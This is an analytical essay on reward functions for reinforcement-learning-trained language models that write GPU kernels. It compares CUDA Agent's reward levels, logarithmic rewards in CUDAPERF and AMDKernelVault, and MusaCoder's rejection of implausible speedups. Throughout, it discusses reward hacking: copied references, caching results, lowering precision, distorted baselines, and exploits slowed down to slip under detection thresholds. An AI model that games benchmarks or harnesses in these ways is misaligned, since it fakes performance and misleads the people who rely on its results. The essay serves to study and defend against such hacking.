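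For a kernel that takes time t and a baseline that takes t₀, "more than 5% faster" means

(t₀ − t)/t₀ > 0.05

which is a speedup above 1/0.95, or about 1.053x. A kernel that beats torch.compile but not eager mode gets only 1. This can happen, because compiling makes some references slower.

Adding 1 to every CUDA Agent score would make the levels 0, 2, 3 and 4 and leave the advantages unchanged, so it matters little that the score for failure is negative. Dr. Kernel's rewards also run from 0 to 4, with 2 for a correct kernel that matches PyTorch's speed. But Dr. Kernel's reward reaches its maximum only at a 3x speedup, while CUDA Agent's does so at 1.053x over the faster of the two baselines.

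### Outliers and easy tasks

Dai and colleagues say they abandoned the ratio because it produces outliers and favours easy kernels, since some operations leave far more room for improvement than others. Their own results vary widely. Their model's kernel ran 73 times as fast as torch.compile on the diagonal-matrix task that CUDA-L1 solved in one line, 24 times as fast on a matrix multiplication followed by a sum, where some algebra removes most of the work, and 3.6 times as fast on a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network.

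If the reward were the raw speedup ratio, going from torch.compile's speed to these solutions would add 72 points on the diagonal-matrix task and 2.6 on the ResNet block. With the levels, it adds at most 2 on either task. The levels also limit the effect of timing errors. If an error makes a kernel at the baselines' speed look 18 times as fast, the raw ratio adds 17 points, while the levels add 2.

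The effect of the bias towards easy kernels depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps a task with enormous speedups from dominating the others. CUDA Agent uses PPO, which only subtracts an estimate made by a second model, the critic. This centres the rewards but doesn't shrink their spread, so the diagonal-matrix task could still outweigh the ResNet block many times over. The argument against ratio rewards is therefore stronger for CUDA Agent than for Kevin and CUDA-L1, two of the projects Dai and colleagues criticise for using them.

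Tasks still differ in difficulty under these reward levels. Before training, Seed1.6 beat torch.compile on 51% of KernelBench's single-operation tasks and on 2% of its full networks. Once the model earns a reward of 3 on a task nearly every time, the critic learns to predict that reward and the task stops contributing much to training. Most of the training signal then comes from the harder tasks.

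### Levels against the raw speedup

To test the reward levels, Dai and colleagues trained a second version of the model whose reward was the speedup over torch.compile for a correct kernel and −1 for a wrong one. They evaluated both versions on the 250 KernelBench tasks, having removed close matches to those tasks from the training data. The reported speedups are geometric means over the correct kernels.

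| Reward | Correct | Faster than eager mode | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over eager mode | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60x | 2.11x |
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.70x | 1.25x |

The model trained on reward levels wrote faster kernels than the model trained on the speedup ratio. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the noise in runtime ratios and to the clear targets the levels provide.

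The levels also pay much better for modest improvements, which may explain as much of the gap. Suppose the agent can submit either a safe kernel that always passes and matches both baselines, or an ambitious one that beats both by a factor of 1.2 but sometimes fails. The safe kernel earns 1 under either reward. If the ambitious kernel passes with probability q, its average reward is

- with the raw speedup, 1.2q − (1 − q), which exceeds 1 when q is above 91%
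- with the levels, 3q − (1 − q), which exceeds 1 when q is above 50%.

The 91% is the same as for Dr. Kernel because the raw reward plus 1 is Dr. Kernel's formula without the cap. Training on the raw speedup therefore encourages safe kernels, and the results are consistent with this: nearly all of the trained model's kernels were correct, but only 60.4% beat torch.compile.

The metrics somewhat favour the levels. One metric is whether a kernel beats a baseline, which is almost exactly what the levels reward. Another is a geometric mean, which gives little weight to the few very large speedups that a raw ratio rewards most. I doubt this accounts for a gap of 36 percentage points, though.

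The experiment measured kernel quality, not hacking, so an exploit that passed the harness would count as a correct and fast kernel in either row. Dai and colleagues also didn't train a version with a cap or a logarithm, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the raw ratio than for levels in particular. The raw ratio also did worse in a smaller experiment in *DRTriton* (2026), which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and didn't measure hacking either. With the raw speedup as the speed reward, 3.1% of the kernels for the Level 1 tasks beat the reference. The share was 14.4% with the speedup raised to the power 0.25, and 18.6% with the logarithm of the speedup.

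### What an exploit still gains

An exploit that passes the checks gets a reward of 3 whether it reports a speedup of 1.1x or 200x over both baselines. That is no more than a kernel without the exploit gets if it reaches the top level, 1 more than if it beats only eager mode, 2 more than if it is correct but doesn't beat eager mode, and 4 more than if it fails.

KernelBench results from before and after training give a rough idea of how often each case arises. The table converts these results into average rewards, assuming that every kernel faster than torch.compile also beats eager mode, and ignoring the 5% margin.

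| Tasks | Seed1.6: average reward | Gain from an exploit | CUDA Agent: average reward | Gain from an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.94 | 1.06 | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| Fused operations | 1.04 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Full networks | −0.02 | 3.02 | 2.72 | 0.28 |

These estimates of the gain are probably low, because the benchmark counts the best kernel from each attempt and assumes that every kernel that passes is honest. Even so, they show that cheating adds almost no reward once the model can do the work, but adds a lot early in training and on hard tasks, which is also when copied references were a problem for Kevin. A model that finds an exploit before it learns to optimise gets the full reward on tasks it can't yet solve, but finding the exploit later would add little.

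The levels do protect good kernels from being crowded out. No reward exceeds 3, so the expected reward can't exceed 3 either, and training never has a reason to discourage an honest kernel at the top level, however common exploits become. Kernels at lower levels have less protection. If a share p of the answers to a task are exploits and the rest fail, the average reward is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

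The average reward passes 1 when exploits make up half of the answers, and 2 when they make up three quarters. Beyond those points, training starts to discourage honest kernels that earn 1 and 2, respectively. With the raw speedup ratio as the reward and exploits at 18x, an honest kernel at 1.2x would fall below the average once exploits made up about 12% of the answers.

Before the main reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own earlier attempts, keeping every attempt with a positive reward except those with wasteful loops or invalid tool calls. The size of a positive reward made no difference at this stage. A correct kernel slower than PyTorch, a genuine 73x speedup and an undetected exploit all pass this filter, and the model learns to imitate each with the same weight.

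### What the harness had to do

Dai and colleagues introduced the levels to make training more reliable and relied on the harness to prevent cheating. The agent has no web access, and file permissions stop it from editing the test and timing scripts. The harness blocks calls to torch.nn.functional, checks the outputs on five random inputs, and waits for the GPU to finish before it stops the timer. The team also removed training tasks whose output is the same for every input, which rules out solutions like CUDA-L1's prepared zeros.

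These checks leave room for exploits. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran an adapted version of them on kernels from CUDA-L1 and an earlier project, the AI CUDA Engineer. Of the accepted kernels that the audit could classify, 56.1% broke its rules. Human reviewers, who allowed openly declared library calls, put the share at about 44%. Most of the violating kernels left the main computation to PyTorch or a library, and far fewer had wrong outputs.

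The audit's rules are stricter than CUDA Agent's, which allow NVIDIA's libraries for matrix multiplications and require them for convolutions. The audited kernels also came from other projects, so these percentages don't measure how often CUDA Agent's own model cheated. But they make it risky to assume that an exploit would fail the correctness gate and earn −1.

### The price of a threshold

A kernel at 1.06x over both baselines earns the same reward as one at 73x. The agent's instructions ask for the best possible performance and say "the faster, the better", but the reward stops rising once a kernel is more than 5% faster than both baselines. Timing noise provides a small incentive to go past that threshold. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2% of the baseline's time, a kernel that is 4% faster than the baseline clears the threshold 31% of the time, and one that is 10%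 faster clears it more than 99% of the time, so any further speedup gains almost nothing.

The trained model nevertheless averaged 2.11x over torch.compile. A single optimisation often brings a large gain, since fusing several operations or removing a matrix multiplication can save far more than 5%. The instructions may have helped too, and the benchmark takes the fastest kernel from a run of up to 200 turns. A higher top level might still have produced faster kernels, but Dai and colleagues report no test of one.

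The other drawback is that the reward jumps at each threshold, so noise alone can move a kernel to a different reward level, and 5% is not a large margin for GPU timings. *KernelAudit* times two copies of the same reference and reports no speedup for a task if the individual timings vary by more than 5%. CUDA Agent's harness averages many runs, which reduces this error a good deal, and the remaining error changes the reward by at most 2 points.

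A small manipulation is more serious because it works every time. Suppose a kernel matches both baselines, and a trick makes it appear 6% faster than both. Its reward rises by 0.06 under the raw ratio, but from 1 to 3 under the levels. A trick that makes the same kernel appear 18 times faster also earns 3. The levels therefore reduce the reward for large exploits and greatly increase it for small ones, which are harder to distinguish from genuine optimisations. Genuine optimisations that cross the threshold also produce the same jump in reward, so a checker like CUDA-L1's, which inspects kernels after such a jump, would inspect them too.

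A kernel can easily gain 5% by reducing numerical precision. NVIDIA's chips have a mode called TF32, which multiplies matrices much faster by keeping fewer digits, and KernelBench's standard reference doesn't use it. *KernelBench-Verified* estimates that turning it on makes the reference more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the tasks. On those tasks, a kernel can clear the threshold over eager mode through the change in precision alone. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, rejected 14.5% of agents' submissions as exploits, and reduced precision was the most common kind, at 6.4% of all submissions.

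CUDA Agent's ResNet solution also uses TF32. Dai and colleagues present this as an optimisation suited to the hardware, and their instructions list TF32 as a permitted technique, so its use was allowed. But part of the 3.6x speedup may come from a setting that PyTorch could also have used, and the reward doesn't measure that part separately.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that at least nine of ten sampled single-operation results in CUDA Agent's public archive match a known pattern that distorts the comparison with the baseline. Ten is a small sample, and a match doesn't show how much of a kernel's speedup is false. Still, the reward levels give up to 2 points for crossing 5%, even if the speedup is false, so some of their 36-point lead over the raw ratio could come from distorted baselines instead of better kernels. Timing both models' kernels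 again, with the reference in a separate process and at the same precision, would show how much.

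## Two logarithmic rewards: a July 2026 CUDA study and AMDKernelVault

CUDA Agent's reward levels limit the reward for a large speedup, but the reward jumps at each threshold. A logarithm also shrinks large speedups, and it has no jumps. Compiler researchers were already using it, mainly because it turns products into sums. A compiler improves code in several steps whose speedups multiply, whereas reinforcement learning adds rewards up. For example, a 2x speedup followed by a 1.5x speedup gives 3x in total, and log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.5 = log₂ 3. *A Reinforcement Learning Environment for Automatic Code Optimization in the MLIR Compiler* (2024) and *Pearl* (2025) both use the logarithm for this reason. *Pearl* adds that the logarithm scales down high values that could make training unstable.

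### What a logarithm changes

With a logarithmic reward, doubling and halving the speed change the reward by equal and opposite amounts. With the raw ratio, doubling from 1x adds 1, while halving subtracts only 0.5. The logarithm also gives timing errors of the same percentage the same effect at any speedup. An error that inflates a speedup by 10% always adds 0.14 to the base-2 logarithm, but it adds 0.1 to the raw ratio at 1x and 2 at 20x.

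An exploit measured at 18x has a base-2 logarithm of 4.17, and a legitimate kernel at 1.42x has 0.51, so taking logarithms shrinks the gap between them from 16.6 to 3.7. But the logarithm keeps rising with speedup, to about 10 at 1,000x, and only a clip can limit it. The kernel with the higher measured speedup also still gets the higher reward.

Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, use an unclipped natural logarithm to guide a tree search over kernels, without any training. A correct kernel with speedup s scores ln(s), a wrong one −2 and a crash −3. A speedup of 100x scores 4.6, which they say keeps outliers from dominating the search. A correct kernel at less than 0.135x scores below a wrong one, though few kernels are that slow. The search scores kernels by measured speedup, whereas an earlier search method had the model grade itself. Measured speedups can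 still be hacked, as CUDA-L1's stream exploit showed, so they are wrong to write that this change eliminates the risk of reward hacking.

The best evidence for the logarithm in training is the comparison in *DRTriton*, where it produced more fast kernels than the raw speedup and also more correct ones, 42.3% against 32.0%. The training algorithm in that experiment makes the result hard to interpret, however. It gives each correct kernel a weight proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the speed reward. If r is the natural logarithm of the speedup, the weight is

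exp(10 · ln s) = s¹⁰

so a kernel at 2x counts 1,024 times as much as one at 1x. The exponential more than undoes the compression. An exploit at 18x next to an honest kernel at 1.2x would take practically all the weight, and even an exploit at 1.5x would take about 90%.

Compression can't fully explain why the logarithm won, either, because raising the speedup to the power 0.25 came second even though it compresses differences more at any speedup a kernel is likely to reach. The logarithm also discounted slow kernels more heavily than the other tested rewards did, which may have helped. It gave a kernel at half of PyTorch's speed about a thousandth of the weight of one that matched PyTorch, while the power of 0.25 gave it a fifth. More than half of the correct kernels in the winning run were no faster than PyTorch, so most of the differences lay in that range.

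*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added running time to a correctness reward for ordinary programming tasks, and the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale mattered very little. With either scale, the score rose by just 0.6 points on a strict measure that counts a solution only if it is correct and at least as fast as the 30th percentile of human solutions. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so timing noise of a few hundredths of a second could hide the differences between programs. A logarithm can reduce the effect of a bad measurement, but it can't recover a speed difference that the harness failed to measure. With longer tests, isolated machines and rewards based on comparisons with human solutions, the study's 32-billion-parameter model scored 30.9% on the strict measure, against 13.7% after training on correctness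 alone.

### CPU time over GPU time

Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, put a clipped logarithm into training. Their system, CUDAPERF, fine-tunes Qwen3-32B to translate C or PyTorch programs into CUDA. It samples 16 candidates per task, allows up to five rounds of refinement and uses standardised advantages. The part of the reward that depends on running the code is

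- −3 if the program doesn't compile
- −2 · (1 − p) if it passes only a share p of the tests
- clip(log₂ S, −0.5, 4) − 0.5 · cv if it passes all of them.

S is the original program's running time on a CPU divided by the candidate's running time on a GPU. The logarithm has a weight of 1, and the clip counts speedups below 0.71x as 0.71x and those above 16x as 16x. Mahmud and colleagues say that the logarithm and clip stabilise training and keep extreme values from dominating it. cv is the standard deviation of the candidate's running times divided by their mean, so it penalises kernels whose running times vary.

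The penalties for wrong answers overlap slightly with the rewards for correct ones. With five tests, a program that fails one gets −0.4, while a correct program with a speedup of 0.71x or less gets −0.5 or less. Therefore, fixing the last bug in a slow program can lower its reward.

A GPU has thousands of small processors, so large speedups over sequential CPU code are common. On held-out C programs, the trained model's geometric mean speedup was 11.02x with five attempts and 3.1x with one. A legitimate kernel at 11.02x earns 3.46 for speed, and an exploit at or above 16x earns 4, only about 0.5 more. The same 16x cap would be very loose for tasks in which PyTorch also runs on the GPU. On those tasks, a legitimate kernel at 1.42x earns 0.51, and an exploit can earn almost eight times as much.

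It is unclear which of these situations applies to CUDAPERF's PyTorch tasks. The formula uses CPU time as the numerator for both kinds of task, and Mahmud and colleagues don't say where the PyTorch references ran. If the references ran on a CPU, a clip at 16x would also stop rewarding further speedup long before the kernels were fast by KernelBench's usual standard.

### What the clip adds to the logarithm

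The earlier example had a group of fifteen honest kernels, spread evenly from 0.8x to 1.5x, and one exploit. Ignoring the other terms of the reward, the raw ratio gives the fastest honest kernel a negative advantage once the exploit's reported speedup exceeds about 6.8x. An unclipped logarithm raises that threshold to about 106x. With the clip, a single exploit can't push this kernel below the average at any speedup. At 18x, the exploit's advantage is 3.72 and the fastest honest kernel's is 0.18. A second exploit at the limit would turn the honest kernel's advantage negative.

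At 18x, the clip lowers the exploit's reward only from 4.17 to 4. Nearly all of the reduction at that speedup comes from the logarithm, and the clip becomes important for speedups in the hundreds. As with other rewards under standardised advantages, neither the logarithm nor the clip helps when an exploit is the only success and all the failures score the same.

The penalty for unsteady timings can at least reduce the reward for one kind of exploit. Suppose the CPU takes 20 milliseconds and an honest kernel takes 10, for a reward of 1. An exploit computes the answer in 10 milliseconds on the first run, then returns the stored result in 0.1 milliseconds on each of the other four. This works only if the five runs share memory, which they might not. The cv of the exploit's timings is 1.9, which lowers its reward by 0.95. The exploit still gets 3.05 if the harness uses the median time and 2.31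 if it uses the mean. Mahmud and colleagues describe the measurement both as a median and as an average. An exploit that skips the work on every run may have perfectly steady timings and so incur no penalty.

CUDAPERF adds a second reward, which the clip doesn't cover. A small neural network predicts the code's speed from features of the source, such as its memory access pattern and the number of threads per block. The program that extracts these features finds kernels by matching patterns in the text, so a kernel that the code never calls would presumably count too. CUDAPERF adds this second reward to the first whether or not the candidate works. If all sixteen candidates fail to compile, each gets −3 from the harness, and they differ only in the second reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies those differences, so training favors the candidates with the highest predicted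 speed even though none of them compile.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the two rewards separately and together. BabelTower is an existing benchmark of C programs with CUDA counterparts. The speedups are geometric means, with five attempts per task.

| Training reward | C programs: correct | Speedup | BabelTower: correct | Speedup | KernelBench: correct | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72% | 6.2x | 86% | 4.92x | 56% | 0.53x |
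| Structural score only | 75% | 6.9x | 81% | 4.6x | 76% | 3.7x |
| Harness only | 81% | 9.3x | 87% | 6.1x | 84% | 4.3x |
| Both | 89% | 11.02x | 94% | 9.02x | 93% | 6.41x |

The combination did best on all three sets, but every run with the harness also used the clipped logarithm, so we can't tell whether either the logarithm or the clip helped. The other ablation varied only the size of the model.

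The KernelBench column needs particular caution because its baselines probably don't come from the same measurements as CUDAPERF's 6.41x. The base model's 56% and 0.53x match exactly what Baronio and colleagues published for QwQ-32B, a different model, on their own set of 100 tasks. The figures for Kevin and o4-mini match that earlier paper too, and its results allowed far more than five attempts per task. Mahmud and colleagues don't discuss reward hacking, and the harness they describe consists of a compiler, tests and a timer, with nothing to check whether a passing program does its work in a CUDA kernel.

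### Squaring the logarithm

*AMDKernelVault* is a collection of about 62,000 HIP kernels and 40,000 Triton kernels from AMD, which also used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. The reward for its Triton training gives 0.4 for code that compiles and another 1.0 if the output is correct. A correct kernel with a speedup of at least 1x then earns

R_speed = min(0.375 · (log₂ s)², 1.5)

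The limit takes effect at s = 4, where log₂ s = 2 and 0.375 · 2² = 1.5. The highest possible reward is 0.4 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.9.

The paper's worked examples are consistent with this. For a kernel with a 2.17x speedup, the squared logarithm is 1.25, which adds 0.47 to the reward and gives a total of 1.87. Kernels with speedups of 5.18x and 9.13x both receive 2.9.

Squaring the logarithm removes two of its useful properties. Doubling and halving the speed no longer have opposite effects, because (−1)² = 1. Without the condition that s is at least 1, a kernel at a quarter of the reference's speed would earn the full 1.5. Each doubling also no longer adds the same reward, since going from 1x to 2x adds 0.375 and going from 2x to 4x adds 1.125, three times as much.

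The table compares this speed reward with a plain logarithm, 0.75 · log₂ s, and a straight line, 0.5 · (s − 1). All three equal 0 at 1x and 1.5 at 4x.

| Speedup | Squared logarithm | Plain logarithm | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.5x | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 2x | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3x | 0.94 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 4x or more | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Between 1x and 4x, the squared logarithm is always below the straight line, so it favours large speedups even more than a capped raw ratio would. Its slope increases up to a speedup of e, about 2.72x, and then decreases. An exploit at 4x earns about 16 times the speed reward of an honest kernel at 1.42x, compared with four times under the plain logarithm. Adding the 1.4 for a correct kernel makes the ratio much smaller, with totals of 2.9 and 1.5.

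The flat start also gives the model little reason to attempt modest optimisations. Suppose it can submit a safe kernel at 1x or an ambitious one at 1.2x, and that failed attempts still compile. To earn the same average reward, the ambitious kernel has to pass the tests 97% as often as the safe one, compared with 84% under the plain logarithm and 91% under Dr. Kernel's reward. One advantage of the squared curve is that timing noise around 1x barely changes the reward. A 5% error adds less than 0.002.

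### How much the cap matters

AMD's researchers say that typical speedups during training lie well below the cap, so it is a conservative safeguard whose exact value has little effect. Their sensitivity table rates the cap's importance as low. They describe the table's ratings as qualitative and give no measured comparison for the cap, only a remark that it stabilises late training against noisy speedups above 15x. Their measured ablations cover the amount of data, the initial fine-tuning and the number of turns.

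The first part of the claim is plausible. The finished model's correct kernels averaged 1.46x on TritonBench-G, a benchmark of 184 Triton kernels, and 1.61x on a smaller AMD benchmark. At 1.46x, the speed reward is only 0.11. But four of the paper's five case-study kernels exceed 4x, at 4.22x, 5.18x, 6.79x and 9.13x. These are selected examples of successful debugging, so they may not be typical, but they show that the model sometimes produces kernels fast enough for the cap to remove any incentive to make them faster.

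A cap limits the reward for unusually large speedups, so a low typical speedup is weak evidence that the cap is unnecessary. The cap is especially important for a squared logarithm, which grows much faster than a plain one. Without it, a reported speedup of 15x would give a total reward of 7.1, and 200x would give 23.3.

Suppose a group of eight contains an exploit at 200x, a legitimate kernel at 1.46x and six programs that compile but fail the tests. With the cap, the legitimate kernel's reward of 1.51 is above the group's average of 0.85, so training reinforces it. Without the cap, the exploit raises the average to 3.4, which puts the legitimate kernel below average, so training discourages it.

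Moving the cap a little may well change almost nothing. Doubling it to 3 would raise the limit from 4x to 7.1x, and few kernels fall in that range. Removing it would matter more, and the researchers' remark about noisy speedups above 15x suggests they would agree.

### Why AMD's researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation

Their training collapsed when they divided advantages by the standard deviation, and they report that removing the division fixed it. They blame the early groups in which nearly every attempt fails, and also the curriculum, which puts tasks of similar difficulty together. Most successful kernels then get a reward of about 1.4, so the standard deviation is very small, and dividing by it turns tiny differences in reward into large updates.

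With this reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly amplify timing noise. Suppose seven kernels in a group of eight run at exactly 1x and earn 1.4, while timing noise makes the eighth appear to run at 1.02x and earn 0.0003 more. The eighth kernel's standardised advantage is √7, or about 2.65. Without the division, its advantage is about 0.0003, and the noise has practically no effect on training.

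The sensitivity table gives a different description of the problem, in which advantages "collapse" to about 10⁻⁸ with the division and are about 0.5 without it. The division alone can't have caused this drop. Rewards between 0 and 2.9 have a standard deviation of at most 1.45, so dividing by it can shrink an advantage by at most that factor. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero with or without the division.

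According to the paper's analysis of equal rewards, credit for compiling is the remedy for that second problem. If 6% of attempts succeed and the reward only distinguishes right from wrong, 61% of groups of eight contain only failures, which all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Giving 0.4 for code that compiles separates some failures from others, and according to the sensitivity table, it raised the usable training signal from almost nothing to about 44%.

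The unnormalised advantage may also explain why AMD's model could learn from this kind of credit, which hadn't worked for Kevin. If one program in a group of eight compiles and the others fail completely, its advantage is 0.35. In the same position, a correct kernel at 1x would get 1.23, and an exploit at 4x or above would get 2.54. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would give all three 2.65.

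## MusaCoder: counting implausible speedups as failures

Caps and logarithms reduce the reward for an implausibly large speedup, but a kernel that achieves one through an exploit still earns more than most legitimate kernels. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts such a speedup as a failure instead. The team, at the chip company Moore Threads, trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to write kernels in CUDA and in MUSA, the company's counterpart to CUDA.

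With s for the speedup over PyTorch, a kernel's reward is

- −1 if the code doesn't compile, crashes, calls a forbidden PyTorch operation or fails every test
- −0.5 + 0.5p if it passes only a share p of the tests
- 1 + λ · min(max(s − 1, 0), m) if it passes all of them and makes no forbidden call.

Here λ is the weight of the speed bonus and m caps the gain in speed that counts toward it. Cheng and colleagues publish neither value. The examples below use λ = 1 and m = 2, so speed beyond 3x adds nothing to the reward, as with the cap Liu and colleagues chose for Dr. Kernel. The highest possible reward is then 3.

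### No bonus for matching PyTorch

Because the formula subtracts 1 from the speedup, a copy of the reference gets no speed bonus. On its own, the subtraction changes little. For any kernel faster than PyTorch and below the cap,

1 + λ(s − 1) = (1 − λ) + λs

which is a raw speedup with a different bonus for correctness. The more important change is that the speed term can't fall below zero. An honest kernel at half of PyTorch's speed earns 1, the same as a copy, whereas Kevin's formula gives 0.8 to the honest kernel and 1.3 to the copy. Copying therefore no longer beats a slow but genuine attempt that passes the tests.

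A copy that went undetected would still earn 2 more than a complete failure, so Cheng and colleagues also need a rule against copying. Their harness, MooreEval, records the PyTorch operations that run inside the generated code and checks them against a list of permitted ones. The list covers routine operations such as reshaping, copying and creating arrays. It excludes matrix multiplication and convolution, so an answer that leaves either to PyTorch gets −1. Like TritonRL's judge, this rule blocks both lazy optimisation and sensible use of NVIDIA's tuned libraries.

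The zero floor has a drawback too, because a model earns no extra reward for improving a kernel from 0.4x to 0.9x. Many kernels may fall in this range. On KernelBench's fused tasks, 92.9% of the larger model's answers were correct, but only 10.2% were more than 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch. Reinforcement learning still raised the share of answers above 1.1x from 6.3% to 15.0% across all 250 tasks.

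### The cost of getting caught

The effect of the −1 reward for a caught exploit depends on how it compares with the rewards for the model's other possible submissions, not on its sign. The same is true of CUDA Agent's negative score for failure. Because MusaCoder gives credit for partly correct kernels, an honest kernel that passes four out of five tests gets −0.1, which is 0.9 more than a caught exploit.

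Suppose a model succeeds on 29% of its honest attempts, about the rate AutoTriton's model had on single operations before reinforcement learning. It could instead submit a hack with a 1x speedup, which earns a reward of 1 if the harness misses it. The table shows the share of hacks the harness has to catch before honest attempts earn a higher average reward than hacks.

| Reward for an honest failure | Reward for a caught hack | Detection rate needed |
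|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 71% |
| −0.1 | −1 | 39% |
| −0.1 | 0 | 78% |

The first row is the same as for AutoTriton's reward of 1 or 0. In the second row, every failed attempt passes four out of five tests, and the harness can miss most hacks without making them worthwhile. This is the most favourable case. Kernels that crash or don't compile also get −1, so the true figure lies between 39% and 71%.

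The third row matters because one passage of the paper gives forbidden calls "zero reward". A kernel caught making those calls would then earn more than any kernel that avoided them but failed a test. The formula and an appendix that assigns a hard failure penalty both support −1, so the zero is probably loose wording.

MusaCoder samples eight answers per task and uses standardised advantages. When the other seven answers fail completely, a detected exploit receives no penalty because all eight rewards are equal, while an exploit that passes still gets the maximum advantage, √7 or 2.65.

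MusaCoder also limits the credit that passes from a later exploit back to an earlier answer. In its second stage of reinforcement learning, the model has up to three turns, and training stops the exchange as soon as a kernel passes. With s₁ here for the first turn's reward and s_best for the best reward in any turn, the whole exchange earns

R = 0.75 · s₁ + 0.25 · s_best

plus a small bonus for early success. A broken kernel followed by an exploit with the maximum reward of 3 earns −0.75 + 0.75 = 0, less than a correct first kernel at any speed, whereas Kevin's discounted sum could favour the exploit.

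### Rejecting the number itself

MooreEval checks speed last, after checking for correctness and forbidden calls. If the speedup exceeds a "physically realistic optimization threshold", MooreEval labels the kernel as cheating and the reward is −1.

Cheng and colleagues don't publish the threshold or report how many kernels it rejected. Elsewhere they call the rejected speedups statistically anomalous, which suggests that the threshold is statistical. Unlike a fixed physical limit, a statistical threshold could rise as exploits spread, as the clip in CUDA-L1 could. The harness also has a setting for clipping excessive speedups, so some runs may not have rejected them. The ablations remove five parts of the training but not this rule, so the paper has no evidence on how much it helped.

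Suppose a group contains six complete failures, an honest kernel at 1.42x and an exploit at 18x. The table shows the effect of rejecting the exploit compared with two other ways of handling it, with the rest of MusaCoder's reward unchanged.

| Response to the 18x speedup | Exploit's reward | Exploit's advantage | Honest kernel's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure again, then accept in full | 18 | 2.62 | −0.04 |
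| Count it as 3x | 3 | 2.21 | 1.12 |
| Count it as a failure | −1 | −0.38 | 2.65 |

The first row assumes that the exploit gives the same result on a second GPU, as CUDA-L1's stream exploit probably would. Training then reinforces the exploit and slightly discourages the honest kernel. With a cap, training reinforces both, but the exploit about twice as strongly. Only rejection removes the exploit's benefit and fully reinforces the honest kernel.

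But rejection applies only above the threshold. If the threshold is 10x, an exploit measured at 9x passes, the cap reduces its counted speedup to 3x, and the advantages are those in the second row. As long as the threshold is higher than the cap, rejection narrows the range of speedups that earn an exploit the maximum reward but doesn't lower that maximum.

Staying in that range may not be hard, because an exploit that skips the computation can run at almost any speed if the model adds a useless loop or does part of the work. Nobody has to teach the model to do this deliberately. If its exploits vary in speed, training discourages those above 10x and reinforces those below. The surviving exploits are also harder to tell from good kernels.

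MusaCoder's feedback could speed this up. When all the answers to a task fail, the system puts one into a later prompt with the harness's error report and asks the model to repair it. That answer could be a rejected exploit, and if the report gives the excessive speedup as the reason for the failure, the easiest repair is to slow the exploit down. Cheng and colleagues don't describe a case of this, and they use repair prompts sparingly and mostly late in training.

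### When the implausible speedup is real

A large speedup can come from a timing glitch, an exploit or a real improvement. Measuring again can identify the glitch, but the exploit and the real improvement still get full credit. A cap limits the reward in all three cases, while a threshold counts them all as failures, which is much harsher on a real improvement.

The clearest example is CUDA-L1's 64x speedup on the diagonal-matrix task. With the 4,096 diagonal entries in a list, A, the reference computes

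torch.diag(A) @ B

and Li and colleagues report that CUDA-L1 replaced this with

A.unsqueeze(1) * B

The full multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, about 137 billion, and nearly all of them multiply by zero or add zero. The short version scales each row of B with one multiplication per entry, about 17 million in all.

MusaCoder's harness would reject that line before the speed check because the multiplication is a PyTorch operation outside the permitted list. The model would have to write the same idea as its own kernel, which is easy, but at a 10x speedup that kernel would fail the speed check. If the other seven answers in the group were correct kernels running at PyTorch's speed, the best answer would get an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. With speedups capped at 3x instead, it would get +2.65.

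A higher threshold would accept this kernel, but no single threshold works for every task. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote kernels for language-model inference. Early runs on one task showed speedups above 1,000x because the harness reused its inputs. The paper also lists among its results speedups of 280x for an input of one token and 125x to 148x for two tokens. Such small inputs leave a GPU mostly idle, so a reference that wastes time on overhead can be hundreds of times slower than necessary. A threshold of 100x would reject those kernels, while one of 500x would accept almost any exploit on a task where the best possible speedup is 1.2x.

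### A limit for each task

The hardware offers a way to set the threshold separately for each task. A GPU can do only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes per second to and from its main memory. A kernel that has to do a known amount of both can't finish sooner than

T_limit = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / memory bandwidth)

This is called the roofline model. The largest believable speedup for the task is then T_reference / T_limit.

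*SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel tasks, computes this limit automatically and calls it the speed of light. Its software traces the PyTorch reference and counts the operations and the bytes that a fully fused kernel would have to move. For example, one task from a language model is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, run on NVIDIA's B200 chip. The kernel has to move about 126 MB and does 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion in all. At the B200's 8 TB per second, moving the data takes 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, which implies a peak rate of roughly 900 trillion operations per second. The limit is the longer of the two times, 0.06 milliseconds. If the reference took 0.15 milliseconds, no kernel that did all of this work could be more than 2.5 times as fast.

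Limits like this vary greatly between tasks. For example, a ReLU on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 32-bit numbers has to read 67 MB and write 67 MB, which takes at least 0.086 milliseconds on an A100 with a memory bandwidth of 1.56 TB per second. If PyTorch takes 0.1 milliseconds, the largest possible speedup is about 1.16x, so a measured 2x is a sign of an exploit. A threshold of 10x would not catch it, and a cap at 3x would still reward it in full.

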